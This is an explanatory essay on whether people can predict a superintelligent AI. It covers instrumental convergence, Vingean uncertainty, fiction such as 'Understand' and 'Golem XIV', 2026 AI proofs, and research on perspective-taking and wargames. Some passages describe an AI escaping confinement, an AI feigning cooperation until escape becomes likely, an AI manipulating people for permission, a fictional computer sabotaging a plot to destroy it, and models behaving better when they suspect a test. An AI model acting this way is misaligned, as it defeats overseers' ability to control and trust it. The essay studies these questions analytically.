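Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that many different goals are easier to reach with the same things, such as more resources and continued operation. An AI trying to cure cancer and one trying to make paperclips would both achieve less if somebody switched them off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It is the main argument for expecting an AI to seek power, and it doesn't assume that the AI has human feelings. Tegmark relies on it when he says you would leave the cell even if you wanted what the children want.

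A simple count shows the idea. Suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose between *k* other outcomes. If we pick its goal at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it will prefer being switched off with probability

1 / (*k* + 1)

With nine other outcomes, that is one goal in ten. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves more general results of this kind for agents that choose the best possible actions in certain simple environments.

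The most obvious objection is that nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Developers train it towards particular behaviour, and they could train it to accept being switched off. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even if an AI's goals were random, the argument would give only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. He found that agents with random desires would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but he found no general tendency to gather resources or improve themselves.

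Cegłowski objects that intelligent beings may not be ambitious. The smartest person he ever met was a roommate who mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft. He also expects complex minds to have complex motives, so a machine meant to make paperclips might write poems about them instead. Gray replies that a very complex corporation can still pursue the simple goal of profit. He thinks designers could give an AI limited ambitions, but only with effort, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness" and companies profit from more capable systems.

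The point about specification was stronger in 2017 than it is now. It applies to an AI whose designers write down a quantity for it to maximise. Today's language models learn much of their behaviour from human writing and feedback, and nobody writes their goals as a single formula. The point about profit still holds, since customers pay for agents that keep working until the job is done.

Even when power would be useful, trying to get it may not be worth the risk. Suppose you can achieve 40 units of your goal by staying in the cell, 100 by escaping, and nothing if the guards catch you. If your chance of escaping is *p*, you should try only if

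100*p* > 40

so *p* has to be more than 0.4. Against five-year-olds it is close to 1, so the story makes escape the obvious choice. Against jailers who test you, record you and can switch you off, it may be much lower, and staying put may be the better plan for exactly the same goal. An AI that cared about nothing except its goal might then cooperate until its chances improved, and its jailers would see the same good behaviour as they would from one that had no wish to leave.

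The goal matters just as much. Tegmark's AI has to help humanity as fast as possible, so any delay is a reason to leave the cell. The children in his scenario may starve if you stay there, which gives a decent person a strong reason to escape. Suppose instead that the children have plenty of food and have asked you to help them only in ways they agree to. Escaping without their permission would then break the instruction you were trying to carry out. People who want AI to stay under human control are trying to give it a goal more like this one. It is hard to make sure that the AI has really learned to require permission, and that it doesn't get permission by manipulating people.

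## Whether a person can imagine a mind better than their own

Tegmark thought of the fishing-rod escape himself, and any other escape he described would also be one that a person had thought of. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen finds the same problem in stories about AI disasters. If a person can describe every step of a route to extinction, taking that route doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

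In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. So a person who could work out exactly what a smarter mind would do would be as smart as it is, at least in that field. Yampolskiy (2019) presents this as an impossibility result, arguing that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system.

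A beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when it has only one legal move. A person with a copy of the program could predict every move by running it, but the computer would be working out the moves for them.

People can still rule some things out. Nielsen notes that a superintelligence couldn't prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics, and probably couldn't solve the halting problem, which means deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. These limits are very loose, because they rule out almost nothing that people worry about.

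### Vinge's unwritable story

Vinge ran into this problem as a young writer in the 1960s, when he wanted to follow his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with amplified intelligence. He sent something similar to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, who replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In a passage reprinted in LessWrong's *Vinge law*, Vinge concludes that writers should keep such characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He adds that they could also be senile, as in one television comedy.

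Writers have less trouble portraying a mind that is faster than their own. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that an author can spend months on a puzzle and let a character solve it in seconds. The character only appears to think faster, because the author has already done all the thinking.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called a mind that only thinks faster than ours "weakly superhuman". He expected one running a million times faster to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years for the mind itself. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

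Most people would answer no, and varying a dog's speed, memory and lifespan helps to explain why. A faster dog still has no language and no way to write anything down. If we also gave it a perfect memory and an endless life, it would remember many smells but presumably still not learn arithmetic. If we replaced it with a population that bred for tens of millions of years, something clever might emerge, since humans descend from animals no cleverer than dogs. But evolution would then have redesigned the brain, so the insight would not have come from speed alone.

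The example of the dog is good evidence that speed can't make up for every difference between minds. It is weaker evidence that some other mind could be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, because we may already have whatever the dog lacks.

### Predicting the destination without the turns

You can predict where a mind's actions will lead without being able to predict the actions themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction, you can't tell whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on. With ten junctions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. But you were confident enough of reaching the airport to get into the car with a flight about to leave.

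In Vingean uncertainty, people become less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about the outcome. The agent doesn't need much intelligence for this to happen. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict next week's room temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, because the thermostat responds to the weather. You can likewise predict that a friend will reach a destination without predicting the route, because the friend will drive around closed roads. Such predictions can fail, for example if somebody leaves a window open in January.

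Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing chess against Mr. G, a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better leads him to expect Kasparov to win, but it doesn't change his predictions about single moves.

LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* makes this more precise with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. Your forecasts for the two players are therefore identical at every turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue, and you have a much better chance of beating RandomBlue.

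If Deep Blue surprises you with a move you thought was bad, the move probably has a strength you missed. But if RandomBlue plays the same move, you were probably right that it was bad, and you can expect to win sooner.

Chess players can put numbers on this kind of prediction. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which a player's expected score depends only on *d*, the number of points by which their rating exceeds their opponent's:

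expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0.

| Rating gap (*d*) | Calculation | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 / (1 + 0.1) | 0.91 |
| 800 | 1 / (1 + 0.01) | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 1 / (1 + 0.001) | 0.999 |

Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851, so his expected score against a good club player rated 2,000 was about 0.993 per game. You can use the formula without knowing any chess openings. The last row is partly an extrapolation, because players 1,200 points apart seldom meet and checking the figure would take thousands of games.

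### A known goal and a record of results

The prediction that a friend will get you to the airport in time assumes that the friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. If the friend secretly wants you to stay another week, their driving skill makes you less likely to catch it. Similarly, a bribe could make Kasparov's rating useless for predicting whether he will win. The more capable the agent is, the more the prediction depends on having its goal right.

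We may not know the goal of a new kind of mind, but LessWrong suggests that we could still learn something from what it builds. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that they carry power efficiently, even if we didn't know what the power was for. We would then know that the builder was capable, but not what it would do next.

An Elo rating also requires a record of results from games with fixed rules and a clear winner, so a new player has no rating until they have played some. A superintelligence would have no record in the contests people most want to predict, such as an attempt to take control of a country, and nobody can run such a contest a few hundred times to estimate a rating.

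A better mind is also harder to imagine when it acts in the open world than when it plays a game with fixed rules. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no superhuman move is possible. Chess allows many superhuman moves, but only on the board. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a beginner can't imagine everything a chess program might do in the game, but knows that it won't upset the board. An AI that can use the internet and hire people isn't confined in this way, and its opponents can't list the moves open to it.

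### Deutsch and Bostrom on whether there is a ceiling

People disagree about whether Vinge's strong superhumanity is possible. The physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. He starts from the fact that every general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Brains are physical, so he concludes that what they do is also computation. He adds that humans have crossed a similar threshold for explanation, in that we can create new explanations with no built-in limit on the subject. On this view, other minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can increase both with machines.

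He also argues that it is a kind of superstition to believe that humans could never explain some part of nature. To us, that part would be like magic, and he sees no reason to believe that any such part exists.

Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding it. A cheap laptop with enough storage could run a superintelligence's program very slowly, but that doesn't make the laptop a great thinker now. A person could follow the same steps with pencil and paper, as Searle does in his Chinese room, and still have no idea what the answers meant. Deutsch would reply that people can also learn, and so rebuild their understanding piece by piece. But Vinge says that a mind that grows for long enough becomes "everything the original was, but vastly more", and he wonders how much fellow-feeling it would have for the person it used to be.

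A chimpanzee lacks complex language, and thinking faster would not give it that ability. Some people think quickly and have good memories but can't recognise a tune, because they lack a specific ability. Bostrom infers from such cases that there may be abilities no human has, and that a mind with them could have as large an advantage over us as we have over other animals.

The obvious weakness of this argument is that the step from chimpanzees to humans may happen only once. A general-purpose computer can play chess and a pocket calculator can't, but there is no further kind of computer that can compute things a general-purpose computer can't, given enough time and memory. If open-ended language and explanation work like that, we can't learn anything about minds above ours by comparing ourselves with animals. Bostrom also can't give an example of a thought that is beyond us, but he couldn't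 give one even if he were right, just as a dog couldn't give an example of algebra.

Differences between people offer a partial test, since by Deutsch's account everyone has the same unlimited reach. A grandmaster who plays thirty amateurs at once has roughly a thirtieth as much time per game as each opponent, but usually wins nearly all of the games. So having thirty times as long to think doesn't make up for the difference in how well they think about chess. The amateurs could perhaps catch up with years of study, which is the kind of improvement Deutsch has in mind.

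Bostrom and Deutsch disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom accepts that humans, like all three forms of superintelligence, might eventually build whatever they need to reach the same results. Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand with unlimited time and help. What an AI could do to its opponents within a year depends on what those opponents can understand in that year, and Deutsch's argument sets no useful limit on that.

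### Nagel's bat

Part of the dispute about imagining better minds comes from confusing two questions. In his 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic. This tells him what it would be like for him to behave as a bat does, but he wants to know what it is like for the bat, and he thinks his own experience gives him no material for imagining that.

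The web page *YouCannotWriteThatStory* links Campbell's rejection letter to Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. But biologists can find out what a bat can do without sharing its experience. They can hang thin wires in a dark room, release a bat and count how often it hits them. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) uses this approach against Campbell, calling his view "silly". We may be unable to imagine being a dog, but we can study its senses and work out what it perceives. A writer could likewise describe a superior mind by what it notices and does.

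This works well for bats and dogs because they exist and we can test them. The essay's examples of believable superhumans are people who need less sleep, in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, and people with carefully selected genes, in the film *Gattaca*. Both groups differ from ordinary people only in degree, so these examples don't answer Campbell's objection to writing about a mind that is better in kind.

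### What the author supplies in "Understand" and "Golem XIV"

Most writers have avoided showing a superintelligence at work. The brilliant child in J.D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), generally regarded as the first novel about superintelligence, dies before he can do much. Characters in later stories die, lose their powers or stay in hiding. In the 2025 essay *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang sees this as a solution to a storytelling problem.

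Chiang had attempted the harder task himself in "Understand" (1991), which is narrated by its superintelligent character, Leon. After Leon suffers brain damage in an accident, an experimental hormone repairs it and keeps making him cleverer. He learns at great speed, controls his own body in detail and stays ahead of the American government. Each is a human skill taken further, and Chiang can show it because he can work out what it would achieve.

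Chiang can only assert the rest. Leon invents a language to help him think, but readers never see any of it. He perceives vast patterns connecting everything he knows, but readers don't learn what they are. In the end a second superhuman, Reynolds, destroys him with one spoken word. It is an ordinary English word, made deadly by a long preparation that Chiang describes only in outline. Bowdoin College's *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's "Understand"* disputes the story's account of how the hormone raises intelligence. The story gives a vivid idea of how superintelligence might seem from inside, but leaves out the decisive thoughts.

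"Golem XIV", in the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, consists of lectures by a military computer that has lost interest in war, with a foreword and an afterword by scientists who knew it. The foreword explains that most of what Golem has said is unfit for publication, partly because no living person would understand it. This lets Lem include only the parts he could write. The scientists also reject the comparison of themselves to children and Golem to an adult, because adults often fail to understand children, whereas Golem can predict what its visitors will say long before they say it.

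Lem is most convincing when he doesn't describe Golem's moves at all. A group plans to blow up Golem's building with a truck full of dynamite. First the brakes jam, then the radio transmitter fails, then two of the organisers fall ill, and finally the dynamite explodes during loading and kills four of them. The accidents get worse and happen further and further from the building. One of the plotters suspects Golem of causing them, but nobody ever finds out how it could have. Like the passenger on the way to the airport, readers see the results and infer who caused them.

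Lem invented Golem's lectures himself. In a note on the book, he wrote that many of Golem's opinions about the accidental creation of man were his own, expressed with more emphasis and pathos. He disagreed with Golem about some things, including whether human emotions are redundant. He wanted Golem to go slightly past the edge of human thought, but human readers can easily follow the ideas he mentions, such as the view that living things exist to copy their genes. A reader who concludes from the book that a superintelligence would be indifferent to power is relying on what Lem imagined.

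### The proofs of 2026

Since these stories appeared, AI has begun to solve problems that the best human minds could not. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP means that no method can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only moderately with the size of the table.

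These proofs fit the pattern of Vingean uncertainty. Mathematicians had stated the problems decades earlier, so the goal was known, but nobody could have written down the steps in advance without already having the proof.

People can nevertheless check the steps. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs have versions in Lean, a program that verifies each line of a proof. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, November 2026). The committee understood the proof well enough to object to missing credit for the human work it builds on, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*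 (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026).

This gives Deutsch some support, because people can sometimes understand a proof that was far beyond what they had managed to find. Nielsen gives a similar example from human discovery, public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. It was implicit in known ideas about computation for years and took a rare insight to find, but students now learn it in an afternoon. The support is limited, though, because mathematicians asked for proofs in a form that people can check. Reasoning that no human could follow would have been rejected, or Lean might have approved it without its human readers understanding it.

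Checking every line of a proof is also different from understanding why the theorem is true. In September 2026, before these proofs, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, 25 in all, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which criticised AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that mathematicians want understanding and that a solution is only a proxy for it. They think the race for solutions is harming mathematics.

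In Chiang's very short story *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), enhanced humans do all the original science, and ordinary scientists spend their careers interpreting the results. Mathematicians are not in that position as long as they can study an AI's proof and use its ideas in their own work. How much they have learned from the 2026 proofs will be clearer once they have had time to simplify and teach the proofs.

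Zahavy claimed in January 2026 that language models were rapidly mastering deduction but couldn't invent new axioms. The proofs confirm the claim about deduction. Whether models can invent axioms is still open, because people supplied the axioms and the questions for these proofs. However, proving a famous problem usually takes new ideas, and it is hard to separate deduction from invention.

### A mind with uneven abilities

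A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly carry a box across a room. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot for ten tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reports that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. It is impressive that a model built mainly for text and code can do this at all, but its score doesn't suggest a mind that surpasses people in every area.

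People expect abilities to correlate because in humans they do. Yudkowsky describes how scores on different intelligence tests correlate with one another and with outcomes such as income, so one strong result is a reason to expect others. That pattern comes from comparing humans, who all share the same basic brain design. He wrote that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than "you are to a petunia", and there is no reason to expect their abilities to correlate the way human abilities do.

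This weakens the premise that an AI is "me, but better". The lower-bound argument requires the AI to be at least as able as I am in everything that the task needs, and an AI can be far better than me at nine of those things and worse at the tenth. Suppose a plan includes five physical steps in a row, and the AI succeeds at each 61% of the time. The whole plan works with probability

0.61⁵ ≈ 8%

no matter how brilliant the planning was. If the AI can try each step a second time after a failure, its chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.39² ≈ 85%, and the chance for the whole plan to about 44%. So a weak ability can hold back a strong mind, and being able to retry, or to hire somebody with hands, can remove much of the obstacle.

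Anyone using the method on a real system should therefore list the abilities the task requires and look for evidence of whether the system has each one. The lawyer's contract task requires reading, memory and legal reasoning, and tests exist for all of them. Escaping from the cell also requires an accurate sense of what a particular guard will believe. The unevenness may shrink as models improve. But people also use these stories to judge systems that fall short of superintelligence, and for those systems the premise can easily be false.

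### Measuring ability instead of imagining it

If imagination is unreliable, one alternative is to measure how far AI has surpassed people. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

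Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. Then:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise)

Suppose a model gives three successive words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2, so the model's perplexity is 2² = 4. Its perplexity would be the same if it had given each word a probability of 1/4, as it would when four words are equally likely. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

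The figure is appealing because nobody has to imagine anything to calculate it. Companies can compute it for any model that reports its probabilities, on any text, and it tends to fall smoothly as they train larger models on more data.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

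The last objection is the most serious for a safety measure. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out a long plan without making it better at guessing the next word of a newspaper article. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep increasing its model's abilities this way while the model's perplexity hardly changed. A company could also easily game the limit by training a model to spread its probabilities more thinly on ordinary text while leaving its skill at other tasks intact.

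It is also unclear what exceeding human ability on this scale would mean. In 2022, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people play the same guessing game for *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, and the people did worse than even quite small models. By this measure, AI passed people years before it could do most of their work. The limits would therefore have to come from another source, such as tests of what models at each level of perplexity can do. A chess rating doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated from chess games and predicts the results of other chess games.

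## How well people predict others by putting themselves in their place

Psychologists have often tested how well people imagine other minds by asking one person to predict what another thinks or does, then comparing the prediction with the truth. Nobody can run this test on a superintelligence, because it requires knowing the right answer. Predicting other people should be easier than predicting a superintelligence.

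### Starting from your own view

Readers of Tegmark's story about the kindergartners imagine being in the cell, notice what they would do, and predict that an adult would try to escape. They don't need a rule about prisoners to do this. According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986, this is how people ordinarily understand one another. You imagine being in the other person's situation, see how you respond, and attribute that response to them. On a rival view, people use an informal theory of how beliefs and wishes lead to actions. The two views are compatible, and people may well do both.

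Simulation is convenient because you can use your mind as a model without knowing how it works. But anything that only you know or feel will affect the prediction unless you correct for it.

Van Boven et al. describe two steps in predicting someone's emotions. People first estimate how they would react in a situation they aren't in, and then adjust for differences between themselves and the other person. Someone imagining a confined AI has probably never been locked up, so the first step is a guess, and the second requires correcting for differences that nobody has measured.

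*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) argues that people work out another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting it in small jumps. After each jump they check whether the new answer seems plausible, and they stop as soon as it does. Usually a range of answers would seem plausible, so people stop at the near edge of that range, too close to their own view.

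In one experiment, the researchers stopped 61 students outside a university dining hall in Vancouver and offered them a chocolate bar for taking part. Each student tasted Coca-Cola from one cup and Pepsi from another, knowing which was which. The students then estimated what percentage of other tasters, who didn't know, would identify the two drinks correctly. The researchers told half the students beforehand that the most accurate estimate would win a $50 voucher for the bookshop.

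The right answer was 50%, because in an earlier test people who didn't know which drink was which had done no better than chance. Yet about four in five of the students thought they could taste the difference themselves. Students with no prize to win estimated that 64.8% of uninformed tasters would get it right, while those who could win the voucher estimated 54.4%.

Suppose the students started from the thought that everyone would taste the difference, or 100%. The first group then covered about 70% of the distance to the truth, and the second about 91%. If someone starts at a distance *D* from the truth and covers a share *a* of it, then

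remaining error = (1 − *a*) × *D*

With *a* at 70%, a distance of 50 points leaves an error of 15 points, and a distance of 500 points leaves an error of 150. Nobody knows whether *a* stays the same when the other mind is very different, but it would have to rise a lot to keep the error small.

In another of the experiments, students read ambiguous emails after learning whether the sender was being sincere or sarcastic. They then estimated how many readers who hadn't been told would think the emails sincere. Students who knew the sender was being sarcastic said 61%, and those who knew the sender was sincere said 78%. Other students gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible, 59% to 73% for the sarcastic emails and 64% to 78% for the sincere ones. The two ranges differ by about 5 points, but the single answers differ by 17, because each fell near the end of its range closest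 to what the student already knew. Anyone asking what an AI would do could therefore write down the whole plausible range before choosing an answer.

People can overcome this bias. The chance of a voucher nearly removed it. In a similar experiment, students with a three-second limit showed a significant bias, but students told to take their time did not. These students could easily tell which way to correct, though, since a drink is harder to identify without its label. With a superintelligence, you may not know which way to correct. It might be more patient than you would be in the cell, or it might see a reason to hurry that you would miss.

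### Trying harder, and asking

If people stop adjusting too soon, telling them to try harder should help, and most people expect it to. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) told 336 online workers about tests of how well people understand others. About 68% predicted that people would do better if they put themselves in the other person's shoes, and 16% predicted that they would do worse.

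The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, most participants tried to read emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, and others tried to spot fake smiles or lies. In the later ones, they predicted what a stranger or their partner thought of films, jokes, activities and opinions. In every experiment, the researchers told one group to imagine being the other person and gave a control group no such instruction.

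Across all 25 experiments, imagining being the other person made people slightly less accurate on average (*d* = −0.23, where *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). With an effect of that size, the average person who imagined being the other would score below about 59% of the control group. The effect was inconsistent between experiments, so it is safer to conclude that imagining didn't help than that it did harm.

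The participants followed their instructions. In the first 15 experiments, those told to imagine being the other person took longer and reported trying harder to see things that person's way. They also relied less on their own knowledge in a test where a girl doesn't know that her sister has moved her violin. But what they used instead of their own view was no more accurate. Eyal and colleagues mention an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their spouse's preferences better by assuming that their spouse agreed with them.

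The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 statements on a seven-point scale, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

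| Preparation | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining their partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would get about three right. Asking helped only with the statements the couples had discussed, so people learned specific answers but didn't get better at reading their partner in general. All the groups were very overconfident, and people who had only imagined themselves in their partner's place were nearly as confident as those who had asked.

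These experiments show that deliberately thinking more about someone's point of view adds little when people have no new information. They don't show that considering it is useless, because the control groups were also thinking about other people's minds. The review *Through a looking glass darkly* similarly concludes that perspective taking improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and that getting the other person's own view works more widely.

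Nobody can ask a superintelligence what it would do yet, but people can ask existing AI systems, or put them in a situation and watch. The results may mislead. In the blackmail experiments described earlier, the model behaved much better when it wrote that it was in a test. Even so, a test can reveal something the tester didn't already believe, and Eyal and colleagues' results suggest that more imagining usually won't.

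### Thinking about a role and acting it out

In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested predictions of real conflicts, which are closer to a struggle over power than opinions about films are. They distinguish role thinking, in which one person imagines being in each party's position, from role-play, in which several people act the parts and respond to one another.

*Role Thinking* describes an experiment in which people put themselves in the place of those involved in nine conflicts and tried to pick the actual decision from a list. The 103 students of organisational behaviour were right 33% of the time, and the 27 naval postgraduates, who counted as experts, were right 31% of the time. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. With only about a hundred forecasts from each group, luck could easily account for differences this small. When groups of students acted out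 the same conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

The best comparison for people who used their own judgement without any special method is in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005). Green used eight conflicts and also tested experts in game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions. He disguised the names and left out anyone who recognised the real case.

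| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over public money | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| The attempted takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
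| Managers deciding whether to buy expensive technology | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's dispute over a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria, over water from the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and their employer, over pay and conditions | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than the game theorists, it would beat them in all eight only about once in 256 tries. The most common result of the role-plays was right in seven of the conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common forecast. Game theorists who had more experience, or who spent longer on a forecast, did no better than the others. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts typically guessed that the game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-play 40%.

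Acting out a conflict probably helps because each decision depends on the one before. Someone working alone has to predict one side's offer, the other side's reply, and the first side's next move. If they predicted each step correctly 70% of the time, they would get the whole sequence right only about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%). A role-player doesn't have to imagine the other side's reply, because another person gives it. Role-play is a little like asking your partner, because the players receive information during the exercise, some of which will surprise them.

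The evidence has several weaknesses. Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, and many of the role-play figures come from only ten groups. Green paid the students but not the game theorists, and there is no sign that the game theorists built formal models. In three of the conflicts, most of the raters he recruited thought that none of the options fully matched what had happened. When he scored forecasts by their usefulness instead, role-play still did better, averaging 6.6 out of 10 against 4.3 for the game theorists.

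Green's first study also had a sixth conflict, about a company's policy on a drug. Armstrong's commentary *Assessing Game Theory* reports that role-play did better in every conflict except this one. Armstrong and then Green left it out of later comparisons because its description involved no interaction with another party. The reason is sensible and fits the idea that role-play works because of interaction, but they made the decision after seeing the results.

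The two researchers also weren't neutral. Armstrong told Knowledge at Wharton that in four decades of forecasting work he had never seen a method produce such large improvements. In 2005 Green found no research comparing the accuracy of these methods except his own and Armstrong's. Independent tests on unresolved conflicts would be more convincing.

The list of options is a bigger problem for superintelligence, because nobody can write one that is known to include something close to the right answer. Green wrote most of his lists after the conflicts had ended, so the forecasters knew that something close to the right answer was among the options. The lists probably raised the scores, but the comparison between methods is still fair because every method had the same help.

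### Games in which someone plays the AI

If acting out a conflict works better than thinking about it, people could also act out the arrival of advanced AI. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as leaders of governments and AI companies. They decide what to develop and how to deal with their rivals, and facilitators work out the consequences. The AI is mostly technology that the teams develop, so the players mainly have to imagine being politicians and executives, the kinds of roles for which role-play has its best record.

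*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilise the game's world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These lessons come from the facilitators, who also decided what happened in the games. A facilitator who believes that stolen AI models matter a great deal will give thefts large consequences, and players will learn to worry about security. The recurring patterns may still be right, but the 43 games shared the same basic rules, so they aren't 43 independent pieces of evidence about the world.

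Kokotajlo, who collected the cases of Cortés and the other conquerors, also led the work on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main actors in a crisis, including governments, a leading AI company and the AI systems themselves.

Whoever plays the AI systems needs to know their goals, which either the organisers or the player must assume. A player told to seek power will seek it, and one given no instructions may act on human motives. The exercise can test whether the other players would notice a hostile AI and agree on a response, but not whether a real AI would be hostile.

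The player also can't think a hundred times faster than everyone else or find a flaw in software that no human could find. If the AI's player announces that it is breaking into a data centre, the organisers have to decide whether this succeeds, so the result depends on their own estimate of what a superintelligence could do. The game adds the reactions of the other players, who may panic, do nothing or make a deal that the organisers hadn't expected.

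Green could score his role-plays against the actual outcomes because the conflicts had ended. The games about superintelligence have no actual outcomes to compare with yet. Some predictions in a scenario like *AI 2027* have dates and can be checked as those dates pass, but they mostly concern the lead-up to superintelligence, and the hardest decisions in the games come later.

Even when an outcome exists, there will be only one to check the games against. In the nine conflicts, role-play was right 60% of the time and guessing 28%. At those rates, one correct forecast would roughly double the odds (60/28) that the games work as well as role-play did rather than only as well as guessing, which is too little to convince anyone who had strong doubts beforehand.

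### When language models play too

Existing AI systems allow a more direct test, because researchers can put people and language models in the same position and compare what they do. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate such teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive and differed on particular actions. Describing all the simulated players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the models chose, although a person who imagined being in a room full of pacifists would surely have expected less aggressive choices.

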